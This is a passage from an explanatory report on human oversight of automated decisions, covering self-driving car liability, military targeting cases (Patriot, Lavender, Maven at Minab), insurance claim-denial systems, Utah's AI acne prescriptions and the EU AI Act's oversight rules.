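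If the car breaks traffic rules, the government can fine that company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend the authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information is a crime, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result.

The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, prosecutors can't charge that person for how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The user is still responsible for matters such as insurance and the car's condition, and must stay fit to drive, so a drunk owner can't rely on the car to get home.

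The user's protection can end after a request to take over, which the Act calls a "transition demand". The car must give the user enough time to respond, keep driving safely in the meantime, and deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. Suppose a car allows ten seconds. If it runs a red light six seconds after the demand and the user hasn't taken over, the company is responsible. If the user ignores the demand and the car runs a red light after fifteen seconds, the user can be prosecuted.

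The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, holds that responsibility should not shift to the user while the system drives. The Act follows this principle until the ten seconds run out. The user then becomes answerable, even though the software may still be bringing the car to a stop. This rule gives people a reason to respond, and it seems fair to someone who heard the alarm and kept watching a film. It would be unfair to someone who had fainted, though the FIA's principle would protect both people.

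Some cars will have no user-in-charge, and their passengers won't be responsible for the driving. A licensed operator must oversee these trips and deal with any problems. If a power cut in London left hundreds of robotaxis waiting for advice, the operator would be accountable for the backlog. If someone is injured, a 2018 law requires the car's insurer to pay the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim doesn't have to prove which piece of software failed.

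Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but no car can be authorised under it until ministers make detailed regulations. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, with permits for small pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services from spring 2026. A person using driver assistance on a British road is still legally the driver.

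## Military targeting: seconds to intercept, hours to choose a target

Software helps armed forces make decisions at very different speeds. The crew of an air defence battery may have a minute to decide whether to fire at an incoming missile, and waiting too long can kill them. Staff choosing a building to bomb usually have hours or days, because the building does not move. They have less time only if commanders choose a faster pace.

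### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that uses radar to track objects in the sky and software to classify them for the crew. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

On 22 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Patriot crew's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming directly towards them. The battery sent an electronic identification request but got no reply, because the Tornado's transponder had a fault that the Tornado's crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

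The inquiry found that if the operators had delayed firing, even within that minute, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They also lacked a full picture of the airspace, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Waiting was also risky, because a real missile could have destroyed the radar and killed them.

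On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Their reports made one another more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches. Both batteries used the same kind of system, so the second report was weaker confirmation than it seemed. The three approvals of Citibank's Revlon payment were also weak confirmation, because all three people shared one mistaken belief.

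US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, disciplined nobody for either shooting. In the Tornado case, it found that the operators had followed their rules and not been negligent (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

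That seems fair to the operators. But the British inquiry also listed the rules and the software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles among the causes. The criteria covered many missiles from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The published findings don't name anyone who was held accountable for the rules or the criteria.

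### What the inquiries recommended

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the 2003 Iraq war. In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 5,000 as a missile, it would have produced about eight false alarms, almost as many as there were real missiles.

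The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also recommended improving the data links between air defence systems and repairing the electronic identification system, which had already performed poorly in many exercises.

More control alone would probably not have saved the Tornado. An operator who sees a missile symbol, gets no identification reply and can't see the wider airspace has little reason to hold fire. The British recommendations moved checks to a time when people aren't in a hurry. Every aircraft would confirm after take-off that its identification system worked, and the Tornado's cockpit would warn of every type of failure. A crew that knows about the fault can follow the procedure for returning without identification.

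American forces still make this kind of mistake. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from a nearby US carrier. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that commanders saw the error coming too late to stop it.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known account of hurried approval in targeting is +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with the news site Local Call. It relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. They described a system called Lavender that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The system was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at its peak it marked about 37,000 people.

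According to the officers, the army began to rely on Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender had classified 90% of them correctly. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it had no real link to the groups' military wings.

The 20-second figure comes from one of the six, a senior officer whom the magazine calls B, who spent about that long on each target and handled dozens a day. B described the human contribution as "zero added value", apart from a stamp of approval. The only check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. A separate look at expected civilian casualties followed.

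In twenty seconds, a reviewer can hear whether a voice is male but can't judge whether the speaker is a militant. B. said a common error occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son or brother. The check would approve that man too, because his voice is also male.

Officers spent little time on each check because the list was so long. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take one officer about 206 hours. At an hour each, they would take 100 officers more than six weeks of eight-hour days. But the army often waited for targets to come home before it bombed them, so there was usually time to examine any one case more closely. B. said that superiors kept demanding more targets, and that when there were too few, officers lowered the score needed for a strike. Lowering the score made the 90% figure less reliable, because it added people who looked less like known militants.

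Two officers said the army also decided in advance that it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The IDF, Israel's military, denies this and says it assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually. A fixed allowance would be a limit set in advance, but it would replace the judgement of each strike rather than restrict the machine.

The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

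Officers can skip an independent examination that a directive requires, so that part of the reply doesn't refute their account. The two sides do contradict each other on what the system does. +972 Magazine has some support beyond the six officers, because it obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence commander described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The evidence for the 20 seconds is weaker, because it comes from one anonymous officer describing their own routine early in the war, and outsiders can't check it against the army's records.

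If reviews were as brief as the officers say, the likely reasons are automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve many targets, according to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence research institute RUSI.

### Maven and the strike on Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, helped make this possible. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and helps staff choose and rank targets.

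A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't show how long each review took, because many people worked in parallel and the military had compiled much of its target list over years.

One of the targets was a working elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The strike killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. Most of what is known about the Pentagon's inquiry comes from two Los Angeles Times articles based on unnamed sources, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) and *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

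| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2017 | Walls and separate entrances divide the school from the base. |
| 2019 | An analyst records changes at the site in a tool that has no link to the targeting database. Staff review the building several more times in later years, but nobody updates the database. |
| February 2026 | Planners prepare the first day's targets. The school is still on file as a military site. |
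| 28 February | Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school. |
| March | Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has ordered an investigation under an Air Force general from outside the command. |
| April | The investigators submit their report, and Centcom begins to review it. |
| 26 November | The Pentagon has still not released the findings. |

The military therefore had more than six years after the analyst's remark to correct the record, but the final check was much more hurried. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the order for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalise targets, and that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

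The Pentagon had also cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. If reviewing a target took an hour, one person would need 125 working days to review 1,000 targets, and ten people would need 12.5. But planners chose not to involve the team, so extra staff might not have helped.

Commanders wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which is a real reason for speed. That reason applies less to a fixed site whose record nobody has recently checked. A safe fallback would have been to leave such sites off the first day's list until somebody had looked at a new satellite image.

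### What Maven contributed

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame human analysts. They say people would have selected the base long in advance, and reviewers would normally have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Software that compares old and new images might have caught the mistake, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

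The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times put more emphasis on Maven's role, saying that some Centcom staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

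Both accounts could be true if Maven worked as its contract required but its users assumed it did more. Adding the feature later doesn't prove Maven was defective before, though it suggests such a check was feasible. The unnamed officials may have reasons to blame either the software or their colleagues.

Maven uses several AI models, including Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview that he didn't know what role Claude or any other AI had played in the strike on the school in Iran (Manson and Chang, *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*). He said the use hadn't violated Anthropic's policies, and that he believed the military had followed the principle that "a human makes the final decision". Admiral Cooper has also said that people keep final authority. But that principle is met even when a person approves a strike on a school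 because the file wrongly lists it as a naval base.

The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting doesn't establish that AI independently decided to attack the school. The outdated record could have misled planners even without AI. Maven's speed may have removed chances to notice the error, but only the full findings could show how much that mattered. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether a person had verified the target, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

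In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". As of late November, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anybody checks the results afterwards, rather than in whether a person or a machine decides.

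### The responsibility gap

Long before these strikes, two philosophers argued that a learning machine could cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning in use can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted.

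In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to autonomous weapons. Suppose such a weapon kills soldiers who are surrendering. Its programmers may have warned that it could behave unpredictably, and its commander didn't choose the victims. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody to answer for each death, and concludes that using these weapons is unethical.

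One objection is that commanders choose to deploy the weapon and designers choose to supply it. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park is responsible if it bites, even without knowing whom it will attack. Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues similarly in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* that commanders can have enough control to be responsible. The objection is strongest when commanders and designers know the risk, and weaker if the weapon passed honest tests and then changed.

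None of the three cases clearly shows the gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe. Patriot's software applied criteria that people had written. Lavender learned from data, according to the officers, and nobody could know which men it would wrongly mark. But the army had measured an error rate of about one in ten, so whoever approved its use could answer for accepting that rate. At Minab, the known failures were all human: an outdated record, a missed remark, and decisions about staffing and pace.

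These cases also don't fully test Sparrow's argument, because people approved the attacks. They show that accountability can be missing even when some people could fairly be held accountable. Nobody punished the Patriot operators, so they did not become a moral crumple zone, but no one above them publicly took the blame either.

### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners want weapons to remain under "meaningful human control". Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, define this with two conditions:

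- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If people have a reason not to bomb schools, a building's conversion into a school must change what the system does.
- *Tracing*: its behaviour can be traced to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

Here, "the system" includes the people and procedures around the software. A person who presses the button satisfies neither condition just by being there.

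The Tornado shooting fails the tracking condition. The operators had good reason to spare a friendly aircraft, but the battery could recognise one only by its signals and flight path, and both were misleading. Whether the shooting meets the tracing condition is less clear. Some people knew from exercises that the identification system was unreliable, but perhaps nobody understood how that weakness would combine with broad criteria and missing radios.

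If B.'s account is right, Lavender also fails the tracking condition, because evidence that a man was a civilian did not affect the final check. It may meet the tracing condition, since the officers who authorised its use knew the error rate. If every target is examined independently, as the IDF says, both conditions could be satisfied.

At Minab, new walls and a playground did not change the target list, so tracking failed there too. If the officials are right that staff expected Maven to catch stale intelligence, those staff misunderstood what the system did, which makes tracing doubtful as well. The two conditions are therefore more useful here than asking whether a person made the final decision. Their main weakness is that they set no standard for how reliably a system must respond to reasons. Every army makes some mistakes, and the definition alone can't determine whether one wrong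 target in ten, or in a thousand, means control has been lost.

### US Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and it sets no minimum time for review.

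The military must test these weapons under realistic conditions and train their operators. A weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from an operator. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

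Some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt from the senior review, including those that protect bases and ships from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The exemption makes sense because such attacks leave so little time, but the Patriot shootings show why testing and training still matter.

The directive is less relevant to Minab. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A missile flying to coordinates that staff have chosen isn't one, even if software suggested the coordinates. The laws of war still require commanders to verify their targets, but the directive's special review doesn't apply to every program that proposes targets. The directive is also department policy, so the defense secretary can change it without a vote in Congress.

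### The Geneva talks

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

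The scope of the text will matter as much as its legal force. If it covers only weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, an army could comply even if an officer spends 20 seconds approving each name on a target list.

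## Medical decisions: insurance denials and AI prescriptions

Many medical decisions can wait. An insurer can take weeks to decide whether to pay for a blood test, and a patient with mild acne can wait a day for a prescription. If review of such decisions is too brief, the likely causes are the number of cases and the reviewers' incentives, as with the target lists in Gaza.

### Denials in 1.2 seconds

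In March 2023, the American news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the health insurer Cigna rejected claims with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". According to Cigna's internal records, its doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former Cigna employees said that the company's PxDx system picked out the claims to reject, and that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 denials.

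Denying 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, or 78 doctors working eight hours a day for 40 days. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At five minutes each, those denials would have taken about five years of full-time work.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to find out whether he had one. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Because van Terheyden had already had the test, Cigna had plenty of time to open his file before refusing to pay.

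### Why nobody opened the files

Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and then a doctor reviewing the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying for a cheap test cost Cigna less than denying it. PxDx lowered the cost of a denial enough to make denying these claims worthwhile.

In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would cause more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Ordinary reviews at $200 each would have cost about $3.6 million, so the plan would have saved money only if doctors didn't read the files. Some Cigna executives asked whether such fast denials were legal, and a former official said the company's lawyers approved the idea.

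Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes pressure to work quickly on other cases, which doctors were supposed to examine individually. Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna for nearly 15 years, said her bosses warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk being fired. She corrected mistakes that a quick reviewer would miss, such as a file in which a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy.

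Day said some colleagues kept up by denying requests quickly. Denying a request often takes longer than approving it, but in these cases a nurse had often already recommended the denial. This is the account of one former employee in a dispute with Cigna, which says its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

### Cigna's reply, and whether PxDx is AI

Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests. The review happens after treatment, so patients don't lose care. Providers in Cigna's network shouldn't bill patients for a denied claim, so most patients don't pay more. On a separate page about the process, Cigna says the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Doctors can resubmit the rest with a corrected code, or appeal.

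If that percentage also held in 2022, the 300,000 denials came from about five million claims, most of which Cigna paid promptly. Prompt payment is a real benefit, and the high share of paid claims counters the suspicion that Cigna built PxDx to reject nearly everything. The complaint about the other 6% remains, because Cigna told those patients that a doctor had judged their tests unnecessary.

PxDx checks the procedure and diagnosis codes on a doctor's bill against Cigna's list of the diagnoses that justify each procedure. More than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test, for example. If the bill has one of them, Cigna pays. Otherwise, the software marks the claim for denial.

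Cigna is right that PxDx need not be called AI, because it doesn't learn from data or make predictions. Cigna also claims that PxDx isn't an algorithm, which is hard to accept because a fixed procedure for sorting claims is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. But the label has little bearing on whether the doctor's review was real, since a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds exercises no more judgement when they come from a simple list than when they come from a neural network.

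### The lawsuits against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors were the ones using PxDx.

Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plans' wording did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also accepted that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request may be unable to oversee the software.

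Because the ruling came early in the case, Drozd had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. He also dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, though he let them try again. The surviving claims concern how Cigna made its decisions, not whether those decisions were correct. In its formal response, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to determine whether some services are medically necessary but denies wrongdoing.

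By August 2026, two plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Trial was set for 30 November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October, Cigna members asked a federal court in California to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people.

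### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, concerns nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient leaving hospital with similar past patients and estimates how long they will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. The plaintiffs were members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for older Americans, or represent members who have died. They allege that UnitedHealth overrode the patients' doctors by ending payment when the predicted stay was over, and that managers pressed staff to keep stays close to the prediction.

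A decision to end nursing home coverage leaves less time for review than a decision on a claim for a blood test already done. A patient whose coverage ends in a few days must either leave or pay for the nursing home while an appeal is pending. A patient who wins the appeal two months later can get the money back, but can't recover therapy missed by leaving.

The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth says nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says clinicians decide coverage under Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

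In February 2025, the court let part of the case proceed. That part, like the Cigna case, depends on a promise in the plan documents that clinicians would make the decisions, according to Chipman and Graham's *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (2026). On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose a wide range of documents about its use of AI, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that these include records of whether UnitedHealth designed the tool to override doctors' judgement.

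On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the suit (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The company wanted to add a "filed-rate" defence, which can bar damages that would in effect change a price regulators have approved. The plaintiffs had objected that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). The ruling was procedural, and the court had not yet decided whether clinicians or the software made the decisions.

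### Why reversals on appeal don't give the error rate

A 90% reversal rate covers only the denials that patients appealed, so it doesn't show how often denials are wrong overall. Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, patients appeal 200 of them, and reviewers reverse 180. If every appeal reached the right result, at least 180 denials were wrong and at least 20 were right. Nobody has checked the other 99,800, so the error rate for all denials could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%.

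The range of possible error rates is narrower when more people appeal. ProPublica reports that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five denials of prior authorisation (approval before treatment) and won about 80% of those appeals. By the same reasoning, between 16% and 96% of these denials were wrong. Even 16% is a serious problem, though that figure may not apply to PxDx denials, which Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

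The reversal rate may overstate the error rate, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake, since the patient's doctor may have sent new evidence. But the patients who most need care may be too ill to appeal, and others may pay a small bill to avoid the trouble. Customers of American insurers appealed only about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021, according to PBS News Hour.

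Independent doctors could measure the error rate by reviewing a random sample of all denials. With 400 cases, the estimate would usually be within five percentage points of the true rate. An insurer could do this every year for far less than the cost of reviewing every claim.

### SB 1120 and WISeR

Before PxDx became controversial, California already allowed only licensed clinicians to deny care on medical grounds. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, extends that rule by barring AI systems, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician competent in the relevant field must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

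SB 1120 covers any software tool, so an insurer can't avoid it by showing that its system isn't AI. But the law sets no minimum time per case and no maximum number of cases per reviewer. California's time limits instead cap how long a decision can take, normally at five business days for a routine request and 72 hours for an urgent one. A doctor could hardly consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds, so a review that short would probably break the law, but it is much less clear whether two minutes would be enough.

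SB 1120 also leaves out many patients. State insurance rules generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves. Federal law displaces most state rules for Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would probably not have helped the plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case.

WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) is an AI pilot in traditional Medicare, which the federal government runs. It began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to help check requests for selected treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse a request.

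WISeR doesn't set a minimum review time or a workload limit either. It also gives the companies a financial reason to refuse requests, because Medicare pays them a share of the spending they prevent. If the share were 10%, a company would earn $500 for refusing a $5,000 operation and nothing for approving it. Medicare also adjusts the payments for quality and can audit decisions, which should deter careless refusals if it audits enough of them.

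A minimum review time would be easy to evade, because a doctor can leave a file open while doing something else. A daily cap on the denials each doctor may sign would be harder to evade. At five minutes each, a doctor could sign 96 denials in an eight-hour day. The PxDx scorecards suggest that insurers already have the figures needed to enforce a cap.

### Utah lets an AI prescribe for acne

In Utah, an AI may now write a prescription without a doctor's approval. The state first tried this with prescription renewals, through a company called Doctronic. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in a letter that even a renewal needs a fresh clinical assessment and that nobody had consulted the board. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state continued the pilot but removed two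 drugs from it.

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began issuing new prescriptions through an AI app for adults in Utah with mild to moderate acne. Patients scan their face and answer questions about their health, and the AI rates the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels. The app does not prescribe oral drugs or treat pregnant patients or people with weakened immune systems, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. If the system's confidence is too low, it refers the patient to a doctor.

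Human review decreases in stages, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes:

| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approve each prescription before it goes out |
| 101 to 500 | Review each prescription afterwards |
| From 501 | Check a sample |

Accounts of the last stage conflict. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes weekly checks, but HealthDay reports that a physician will check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

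Nolla puts the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah at 61 days. Waiting one more day for a doctor's approval would add little to that, so speed is a weak reason to drop the approval. Cost is a better reason. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour and a review takes five minutes, each review would cost $12.50, while patients pay about $5 a month for the app. Checking one prescription in ten would cut the average cost to $1.25 per prescription.

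Reviewing prescriptions afterwards is also more reasonable for acne creams than for many drugs, because the usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient can stop using the cream. Nolla must tell the state about harmful events within 24 hours and report how often its AI agrees with the physicians. Unlike Cigna's doctors, the Utah physicians begin by examining every case, and their employer has to share the results.

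### What a clean record can show

Suppose physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 cases. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If serious errors occur at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true error rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 cases would be about 5%. So 100 cases without an error are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to about 3%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases, so for 500 cases without an error it is about 0.6%. If Nolla then treated 10,000 patients, a rate of 0.6% would mean 60 serious errors.

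The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, that they resemble future cases, and that reviewers recognise every serious error. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors, the limits double:

| Cases with no serious error found | Limit if reviewers recognise every error | Limit if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

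Reviewers may well miss errors, because they might see the AI's choice before forming their own view, and a photograph may not show what they need to know. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports Nolla's figure of more than 96% agreement with doctors in internal tests. That figure doesn't measure serious errors, because two good dermatologists can choose different creams, and a doctor and an AI can both mistake another skin disease for acne.

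The overall limit can also hide a problem with one drug. If the 500 patients are spread evenly over the eight medicines, each has about 62 cases, and a medicine with no errors in those cases could still have an error rate of almost 5%. The Doctronic pilot was stricter on this point. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If Nolla changes its AI after the 500th patient, the earlier record is weaker evidence about the new version.

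Once physicians check only a sample, they may take months to notice a problem. Suppose Nolla issues 500 prescriptions a month, 1% contain a serious error, and a physician checks a random 10%. Each month's sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of containing an error. Finding the first would take about two and a half months on average, and by then the AI would have made about a dozen. Splitting the same sample into weekly checks would find errors sooner, though it wouldn't find more of them.

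Random checks work better alongside other evidence. Nolla asks patients about their progress every week, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that those who don't improve go to a clinician. These check-ins could reveal a bad choice of cream much faster than a 10% sample, but only if patients reply and the harm is visible.

### The clinician's name on the prescription

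HealthDay reports that each Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name even when no person wrote it. For the first 100 patients, a physician has seen the case and can refuse the prescription, so it is fair to expect that physician to explain the decision. For later patients, the named clinician may not see the prescription before the patient starts using the cream. Blaming that clinician for an individual error would make them a moral crumple zone. A Cigna doctor whose signature appears on a denial that software selected is in a similar position, though that doctor had the chance to open the file.

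Nolla should answer for what its AI prescribes, and the physicians who approved the list of treatments should answer for that list. Utah officials agreed to waive the law that normally requires a licensed prescriber. They also chose how quickly to reduce the physicians' review, although the Utah Department of Commerce says such an agreement does not endorse a company's technology. If a serious error appears in the 600th case, officials should have to explain why they considered 500 cases enough.

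## What the law requires of human reviewers

European law goes into more detail than California's SB 1120 about what a human reviewer must be able to do. The main rules are in the AI Act, which covers how companies build and use risky AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights when a machine makes decisions about them.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest ordinary duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or assesses welfare claims, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices. Article 14 is mainly a design rule for the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as of July 2026, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system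 effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

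Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan. The loan officer may need to know that the software is unreliable for people who have recently moved to the country, and must have a way to approve the loan anyway.

The provision on automation bias is weaker than the others because it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the problem. A provider might try to satisfy it with a warning in the manual, which would do little for an overseer who has 15 seconds per case.

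Article 14 applies alongside other duties. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity among them. Human oversight is meant to address the risks that remain after the provider has met those duties, so having a capable reviewer doesn't excuse the provider from making the system accurate.

An extra rule applies to remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. According to the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, the second person can review the first person's decision, or each can judge the case without knowing the other's answer. The second arrangement prevents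 one reviewer from copying the other, though both still know that the software found a match.

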